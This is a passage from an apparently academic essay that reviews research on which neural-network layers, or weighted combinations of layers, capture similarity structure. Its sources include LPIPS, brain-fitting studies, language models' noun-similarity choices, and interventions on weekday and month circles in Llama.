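2. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the five layers.

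With all weights at 1, the result depends only on the cosines between the two pictures' lists. To find the 1,152 weights of the learned version, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, colour shifts and errors typical of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and adjusted the weights until the distances predicted people's choices. They reset any negative weight to zero so that a larger difference in a channel could never reduce the distance between two patches.

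A measure's score is the average percentage of people who agree with its choice. People scored only 73.9, because they often disagree with each other. Comparing pixels directly scored 63.2, and a network with random weights scored 64.3.

| Classifier | All weights equal | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| VGG | 67.0 | 69.2 |

The learned weights added 0.9 to 2.2 points, so most of the improvement over pixels came from the classifiers' original training. On the output of real programs, such as ones that sharpen or colour pictures, the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all of AlexNet on the human judgements, its score on these pictures fell to 64.3, below the 65.0 it had reached with equal weights.

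They also ran a test closer to Rosenthal's kind of evidence, in which people saw two patches in quick succession and said whether the patches were the same. Across the measures, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.93. So for small distortions, evidence from comparisons and discrimination favours much the same measures. The result does not cover large differences, such as the one between red and turquoise, where Rosenthal and Clark disagree.

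### Whether a combination beats its best layer

Rosenfeld and colleagues also repeated the LPIPS tests with one layer at a time and no learned weights. They had three networks and six kinds of picture, which makes 18 comparisons. The learned combination was ahead of the best single layer by about 0.3 points on average, and in seven of the 18 the single layer was ahead. The best layer, numbered from 1 for the earliest of the five they tested to 5 for the last, varied widely:

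| Pictures | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors typical of neural networks | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Colouring | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Deblurring | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Added video frames | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sharpening | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Blur, noise and similar distortions | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The comparison slightly favours single layers, because Rosenfeld and colleagues picked the best one on the same pictures they used for scoring. It still shows that the learned weights are a poor guide to which layers capture similarity, since very different weightings can get almost the same score. In AlexNet, 71 per cent of the second layer's weights were zero, compared with 28 per cent of the fifth layer's, yet the second layer alone did as well as the full combination on deblurred pictures.

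Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the distortions are simple enough for many layers to detect. Combining features helped much more with lookalikes, which can resemble each other in shape, pose or layout. The best sum used four sets of features and found more than twice as many partners as the best single set.

A recent similarity measure for aerial and satellite pictures is also motivated by differences between layers. In *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing*, Underwood, Bosch and colleagues (2026) damaged 100 scenes in eleven ways, in steps of increasing severity, and looked for the layer that responded most steadily to each. Layer 0 was best for blur, layer 4 for haze, layer 8 for inserted objects and layer 9 for shifted pictures. They argue that layers must be combined because real errors come mixed, and the layer best for one may miss another.

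Underwood and colleagues' measure averages seven layers with equal weights, after converting each layer's distances to a common scale. It uses no human judgements to set the weights. It picked the picture closer to a reference in 89 per cent of cases on average, compared with 55 per cent for the cosine between the network's final outputs. Underwood and colleagues point out that they also changed how they compared pictures, by using attention, so the gain may not come from combining layers. They also do not report how the best single layer did on these tests. A simpler way of rescaling the layers lowered the score on one test from 96 to 90 per cent.

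In language models, a combination can do worse than its best layer. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) tested four models on five text classification tasks. A learned weighted sum of the layers scored below the best single layer in all 20 cases. Unlike LPIPS, the weighted sum adds the states themselves, so a difference of +1 in one layer can cancel a difference of −1 in another.

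Small added networks that combined the layers in more complex ways did much better. In sorting bank customers' questions with Llama 3, one of them reached 92.9 per cent, compared with 71.9 for the best single layer. But a small network trained on the last layer alone reached 86.7, so most of the gain came from adding a trained read-out rather than from using several layers.

### Fitting layers to the visual cortex

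Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, tested how closely a weighted combination of a network's layers can reproduce the similarities between pictures in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that responds to objects. They compared nine image classifiers, with 8 to 201 layers, against a table of distances in IT from fMRI recordings of 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures.

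One study fitted the weights in two stages. Within each layer, it found the 100 directions along which the layer's states varied most, computed a distance table for each direction, and chose non-negative weights so that the weighted sum of these tables best matched the brain's table. A second set of weights then combined the layers. The result was tested only on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

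With weights for whole layers only, the trained networks explained about a fifth of the variation that any model could explain, given how much people differ. Adding weights inside the layers raised this to 48 per cent. It also raised networks with random connections from 12 to 21 per cent, so an untrained network with weights inside its layers did about as well as a trained one without them. Fitting also removed most of the differences between the nine networks, leaving them no more different from each other than people are.

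The same networks could also match V1, with more weight on early layers, even though V1 and IT arrange the pictures very differently. On average, one person's V1 table had a correlation of 0.38 with the group's V1 table but only 0.16 with the group's IT table. Before fitting, the networks matched V1 best at 59 per cent depth and IT at 56 per cent. Fitting the weights changed the best depths to 48 per cent for V1 and 70 per cent for IT, which is the expected order, with the earlier area matching earlier layers.

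Fitting weights to people's similarity judgements also changes how layers compare. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) found that fitting weights within each layer improved the match to those judgements for late layers but not for early or intermediate ones.

Storrs and colleagues note that fitting always moves a model away from its "native" feature coding, and they recommend unfitted networks to researchers who want to know what training alone produces. The same advice applies to anyone looking for a network's own quality space. If one network can be fitted to match two brain areas with different similarity structures, a good match after fitting can't show which structure is the network's own.

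### Where weights could come from

Weights fitted to human judgements or brain scans produce a space of human similarity built from the network's features. This space can be an excellent model of people, but as with the choice of a single layer, fitting to people with typical colour vision could add a red-green distinction that the network as a whole does not make.

Human judgements of similarity also vary with what people attend to. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. A fixed set of weights can give only one answer, whether people are attending to colour or to shape. A newer comparison, *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), tests how well models match people's choices between edited and generated pictures. LPIPS scores 69.5, and GPT-5.4, a general model that can answer questions about pictures, scores 77.9.

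A researcher could also choose the layer weights that best predict which of two colours the network itself picks as more like a third. The resulting space would reflect what the whole system treats as similar, which is much closer to what Rosenthal and Clark describe. But the network's choices would then define the space, and the layers would only help to explain how the network makes those choices. Two sets of weights that predicted the choices equally well would therefore describe the same quality space.

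Weights could also reflect each layer's influence on the output, which requires no fitting. For example, a network might multiply its input by 2 in the first layer and by 3 in the second, which is the output layer. Two inputs that differ by 1 then differ by 2 after the first layer and by 6 after the second. A change of 1 in the first layer's state changes the output by 3, and the same change in the second layer's state changes it by 1. Multiplying each difference by its layer's influence gives 6 for both layers (2 × 3 and 6 × 1).

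The two results agree for a general reason. If J(ℓ) is the matrix of effects that small changes at layer ℓ have on the output, then for similar inputs

J(ℓ) · (h_x(ℓ) − h_y(ℓ)) ≈ output for x − output for y

at every layer, provided that h includes the states of all tokens. Every layer then gives the same distances, and adding them up contributes nothing. The result is a space of differences in output, and the question of which layer to use disappears. With only one average influence per layer, the layers would differ again, but the total would include differences that the output ignores.

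### Free weights and several read-outs

A critic can object that a combination with enough free weights fits almost anything. The AlexNet version of LPIPS has 1,152 weights, and 48 pictures form only 1,128 pairs, so if the weights could be negative, they could in general reproduce any table of distances between the pictures exactly. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (2025) describes a family of measures that limits the weights further, requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1, although the second condition fixes only the overall scale.

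Because weights cannot be negative, if *a* is closer to *b* than to *c* in every layer, it is also closer to *b* in every combination of whole layers. A researcher can find these comparisons without fitting any weights. Where layers disagree, the result depends on the weights. In the example with layers A and B, after scaling, *a* is closer to *b* than to *c* only if layer B's weight is more than 25 times layer A's.

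Testing on new pictures, as Storrs and colleagues did, protects against fitting noise. But it does not show that the weights belong to the network, because regularities in human perception also carry over to new pictures.

The best argument for combining layers is that different read-outs use different layers. In a transformer, attention at each depth compares tokens by their states at that depth, so a model might compare two colour words at layer 8 and again at layer 20. A similarity table built from either layer alone would miss one of these comparisons. A measure that sums one term per read-out, with each term computed only in the directions that read-out uses, would include all the relations the model uses.

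Which layers matter to later tokens depends on the prompt. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz scrambled the states of earlier tokens, the depth at which this stopped harming the model's answers differed between recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. Weights based on how much each layer is used would therefore differ from task to task, and a single fixed set would be an average over whichever prompts the researcher had chosen. The Feedback Transformer is an exception, because its later tokens read a weighted sum of all the layers, with weights learned in training. This gives a reason to use one particular combination of layers in that network that doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of weights.

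## Which layers match the network's own similarity judgements

A network's own similarity judgements are better evidence about its quality space than human judgements, which are evidence about people. A researcher can ask a language model how similar things are, build a table from its answers, and compare it with the similarity table for each layer. The answers come from the whole model, which is where Rosenthal looks for a perceiver's abilities.

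### Asking eight models which nouns go together

Schiekiera and colleagues made this comparison with eight language models further trained to follow instructions, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models have 28 to 42 layers. The researchers tested each model on the same 5,000 nouns in two tasks that psychologists use with people, running more than 17.5 million trials in total.

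In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue noun and a list of 16 others and had to pick the two "most similar or closely related" to the cue. For each cue, Schiekiera and colleagues shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 lists, so that every noun appeared with the cue exactly once. This task accounts for about 12.5 million of the trials. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and had to name five associated words. Its choice of words was partly random, and the researchers repeated the task 126 times per cue. The forced-choice task yielded 626 responses per cue, and the free-association task yielded 630.

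To turn the responses into a similarity table, the researchers gave each cue a row with one number for every possible response. The number for cue i and response j is

weight(i, j) = max( 0, log [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) · P(j) ) ] )

where P(i, j) is the share of all responses that pair i with j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of the cue and the response. A word that the model picks for almost every cue gets a weight near 0. The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. "Dog" and "cat" therefore count as similar if the model picks much the same words for both, even if it never picks "cat" for "dog".

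Schiekiera and colleagues then used RSA to compare this table with the hidden-state table at every layer after layer 0. For reference, they also compared the hidden states with those of the other seven models, with FastText (an older set of fixed word vectors) and with BERT.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
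| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The gap between the two tasks probably comes more from the tasks than from the hidden states. In free association, the models repeated themselves and gave only about 22 different words per cue, so the rows for two cues seldom overlap. In forced choice, a model chose up to 626 different words per cue, and most rows overlap to some extent. A low match between a layer and a network's behaviour can therefore result from a poor measure of the behaviour.

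A model's hidden states resembled those of other models much more than a table made from its own choices. The comparison favours the other models, because their table averages about 250 layers, which the researchers recorded with the same prompts and in the same form. Even so, much of the similarity structure is evidently common to all eight models, so when a layer matches a model's choices, part of the match comes from structure that any similar model would share.

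Schiekiera and colleagues tested how much a model's own responses help predict its hidden-state similarities, using nouns they had left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9 per cent of the variation on average, and adding the model's own responses raised this to 58.7 per cent. Yet a classifier that saw only forced-choice similarities identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96 per cent of the time. So each model has its own pattern of choices, but its hidden-state similarities reflect only a little of what is distinctive about that pattern.

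Forced choice is also a looser test than a judgement of similarity. The instructions give "cat" and "leash" as the right picks for "dog", but a leash is only associated with dogs, not similar to them. These models have also only read about the things the nouns name. The results are therefore about relations between word meanings, and applying them to perceptual qualities such as colours requires a further inference.

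### A peak that moves with the prompt

Schiekiera and colleagues recorded each noun's states in four settings: the 50 web sentences, the question about its meaning, the forced-choice instructions without the list of 16, and the free-association instructions. The layer that best matched the forced choices depended on the setting.

| Text around the noun | Mean match, forced choice | Mean match, free association | Depth of best match, forced choice |
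|---|---|---|---|
| Question about its meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 30% |
| 50 web sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | about 72% |

In a model with 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 10 and 23. They are averages, and the models varied widely. The mean match was 0.55 for the Gemma model with the forced-choice instructions but 0.08 for the Qwen model with the web sentences. When the researchers averaged the models layer by layer, the curve for the web sentences peaked at layer 42, which only the Gemma model has, so that peak reflects one model.

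Schiekiera and colleagues think that averaging over many sentences dilutes the noun's meaning by mixing its senses and topics. The next token may also matter. In each short prompt, the same text follows every noun, such as the question mark after "What is the meaning of the word dog". States near the output serve to predict the next token, so they need not differ much from noun to noun. In web sentences, different words follow different nouns, so the late states have to differ too. If this explanation is right, the peak depends on what the model has to predict after the noun.

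The weights and the model's choices are the same in all four settings. If one layer held the quality space, changing the text around a noun should not move the best match from the first third of the network to the last third. Loyola and colleagues' best layer for colours also changed when they read different tokens.

One could still argue for a single layer by using only the forced-choice instructions, because they are closest to the situation in which the model chooses. This reason does not depend on the results, and it favours a depth of about 30 per cent. But Schiekiera and colleagues compared states from separate prompts, each with one noun. In a real trial the prompt also contains the 16 candidates, whose states depend on the cue and on the candidates before them. Recording the states of the cue and the candidates during the trial itself would give the distances available to the model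 when it chose.

Distances within one context appear to be more stable. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the days of the week, whose states in many language models lie in a circle in calendar order. In thousands of 16-token web excerpts ending in the name of a day, they replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven states by about the same amount in the same direction and mostly kept their arrangement. Subtracting this common shift reduced the distance between a day's states and their average across excerpts from 0.65 to 0.23 circle radii. In the web-sentence setting, every noun has its own 50 sentences, so differences between the sentences could add to the distances between the nouns.

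The peak at 30 per cent also isn't specific to the model's own choices. In the three short prompts, the curves for the different reference tables rose and fell together across depth, with an average correlation of 0.85. Comparing the layers with FastText alone would have given a peak at much the same depth. That depth is probably where a noun's general meaning is easiest to read from its state.

### Pictures that a classifier sorts alike

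An image classifier cannot answer questions, but we can tell which pictures it treats alike because it gives them the same label. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one that built LPIPS on AlexNet, compared these labels with AlexNet's layers in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images*. The last of AlexNet's eight layers gives the probabilities of 1,000 categories.

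They started with 40 photographs from 40 categories and made two altered pictures for each:

- A noise image gets the photograph's label from AlexNet with more than 99 per cent confidence but looks like meaningless noise to people.
- An interference image gets a wrong label from AlexNet, again with more than 99 per cent confidence, but looks almost the same as the photograph to people.

For each layer, Zhang and colleagues made separate tables of the distances among the 40 photographs, among the noise images and among the interference images. They measured how well the photographs' table correlated with each of the other two. If a layer arranged pictures as AlexNet labels them, the noise images should match the photographs better than the interference images do. In layers 1 to 6, the interference images matched better. At layer 7, the pre-output layer, the two did not differ significantly.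 The noise images matched better only at layer 8, the output.

The method compares whole tables, so it does not show that a noise image lies close to its own photograph. Suppose three photographs lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and their noise versions lie at 100, 101 and 105. The two tables of distances are identical, although every noise image is far from its photograph and much closer to the other noise images.

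The result at the output also follows almost directly from how the researchers made the pictures. They adjusted the pixels until the probability of the chosen category passed 99 per cent, but the procedure did not require the hidden states to change in any particular way. The mismatch between the hidden layers and the labels for these pictures is weak evidence about how those layers arrange ordinary photographs.

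Still, the study counts against one defence of the pre-output layer. Plain distances in that layer did not clearly follow the classifier's own sorting, even though only a single matrix and a softmax separate the layer from the output.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned three people while they looked at the same 120 pictures. In all five visual areas they examined, the interference images matched the photographs better than the noise images did, which agrees with how people see them. But an interference image has almost the same pixels as its photograph, so an area that responded only to local contrast and edges would give the same result.

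### A test that could decide between layers

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that their analyses are correlational. Even a strong match does not show that particular features of the hidden states cause the choices. They propose modifying or removing parts of the states and checking whether the similarity structure of the model's responses shifts as predicted. Applied to the choice of a layer, the test would run as follows:

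1. Ask the model whether purple or orange is more like blue, and note the probability of each answer.
2. At one layer, move the state of "blue" some of the way towards "orange" and run the remaining layers.
3. Predict from the distances at that layer how far the answer should change, and compare this with the actual change.
4. Repeat the procedure at every layer and for many colours, along with moves of the same length in random directions.

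In a hypothetical case, the states at one layer lie on a line, with purple at 0, blue at 4 and orange at 10. Asked whether blue is more like purple or orange, the model picks purple 80 per cent of the time. If the distances govern the choice, moving blue to 5 should lower that share to about 50 per cent, and moving it to 6 should lower it to about 20 per cent. If the model instead keeps picking purple until blue reaches 7 and then switches abruptly, its similarity judgements do not follow the distances at that layer.

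A change at layer 4 passes through every later layer, so changes at many layers would have some effect on the answer, and an effect alone can't single out one layer. The layers could be distinguished by how closely the size of the change in the answer matches the distance moved. A layer where the two match would meet the exploitation criterion.

The choice of token matters too. Once information from "blue" has passed to later tokens, moving the state at "blue" has no effect, and the researcher has to move the state at the last token instead. No published experiment does exactly this with similarity choices, but several come close.

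### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers lost less accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

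An earlier study found the same in image networks with residual connections, but not in those without them. A common interpretation is that neighbouring layers in a residual network hold similar representations, which is another reason not to single out layer 16 over 15 or 17.

But deleting layer 16 removes only what it adds to the running sum, so layer 17 receives nearly its usual input. The experiment therefore shows that the model can mostly do without layer 16's addition, but not how much the state at that depth matters. Next-token accuracy is also a rough measure, because a model could keep most of its accuracy while its similarity choices changed. Repeating the forced-choice task after each deletion would show which layers' additions affect those choices.

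Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, based on eight models. The model first combines neighbouring tokens, then builds up features specific to the task and the things mentioned. From about halfway through the layers, its states align more with the vocabulary, and the last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features it no longer needs. Like the middle band that Gurnee and colleagues describe, these stages are a reason to look for a quality space in a range of layers rather than a single one.

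### Moving states around the circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and similar prompts about months. The models' states at the starting day or month formed a circle in calendar order. To test whether the models used this circle, Engels and colleagues moved the state to another day's place on it and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the prompts. They then measured how far the output scores shifted towards the answer for the new day.

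In the early layers, the change had almost the same effect as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect fell off at layers 15 to 17 because that is where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. The circle therefore matters across a range of early layers.

Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's. This shows that the model uses the position, but not that it uses the distances between positions, because a model that treated the seven positions as unrelated codes would pass the same test.

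Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested degrees. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 states for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's outputs, where each point is a set of probabilities for the seven days and for all other words together. The distance between two outputs p and q was the Hellinger distance,

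d(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. They added up small steps of this distance along the output curve and compared the totals with distances between the layer-28 states. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

| Concept | Correlation using distance along the state curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
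| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The right-hand column shows a problem for RSA, which usually relies on Euclidean distances or cosines. A layer may order ages well along a curve and still score poorly because the curve bends back towards itself. The correlations in the left-hand column are less impressive than they look, because both curves pass through the items in their known order. Both distances therefore grow with the number of steps between two items, and they will correlate highly unless the spacing is very uneven.

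The interventions avoid this weakness. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the layer-28 state along the curve from one day to another, the output passed through the days in between in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also searched for states that would make the output follow its own curve, and the states they found lay closer to the state curve than a straight line did. So at this layer, the output changes roughly in step with the state.

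A second set of tasks is relevant to whether a model has one fixed similarity structure. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. The model's states came to reflect the grid, and distances along a surface fitted to these states correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs. The words were not arranged this way before the prompt, so this similarity structure is specific to that context.

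Gupta and colleagues found that layer 28's depth, 87.5 per cent of the way through Llama, explains much of the match. They moved the state of a weekday around the circle at layer 2 and recorded how the model's output changed. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them, so equal moves had unequal effects. This happened both with the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used and with neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". When they moved the state at layer 28, the output changed smoothly.

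Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness at layer 28 to its closeness to the output. A change in the state there translates almost directly into a change in the scores, whereas later layers can amplify or suppress a change at layer 2. A layer near the output may therefore pass the test only because little processing remains, so a good match there is weaker evidence than the same match at layer 10.

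They also tested whether the points between two days represent anything. Time of day was one candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the state towards Tuesday. But moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance off the circle, along a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the state moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Llama has seven separate states for the days, arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful in between.

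A table of distances between the seven days would look the same whether the circle was continuous or just seven separate points. RSA therefore could not have found this difference, which matters for a quality space. If positions near Monday all have the same effect, then by Rosenthal's discrimination criterion they count as one place, however far apart they lie in the layer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to show separate states because there are only seven of them. They leave colour, which varies continuously, for later work.

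Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked whether Llama-3.1-8B works out its answers by moving around such circles. For "six months after August", the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August on the circle of months and going half-way round. The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, and relies on 28 units of the feed-forward network that the model also uses for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours.

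Feucht and colleagues took the part of the layer-18 state that carries the answer to "6+8=" and inserted it into prompts about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Inserting a state from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when transplanted, so at this point the model had not yet treated them as the same month.

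Feucht and colleagues still found the circle of starting months across the layers at the token for the month. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because the model may read the starting month from its place on the circle and then compute the answer with numbers.

At layer 18, the same network therefore orders months in two ways. At the token for the month, neighbouring months lie close together. At the last token, the model represents the sum through its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, among others. On those three cycles, 14 has the same position as 4, which stands for April. It has a different position from 2 on the cycles of 5 and 10, although 14 and 2 both stand for February. Someone who picked layer 18 would still have to say which token's ordering was the quality space.
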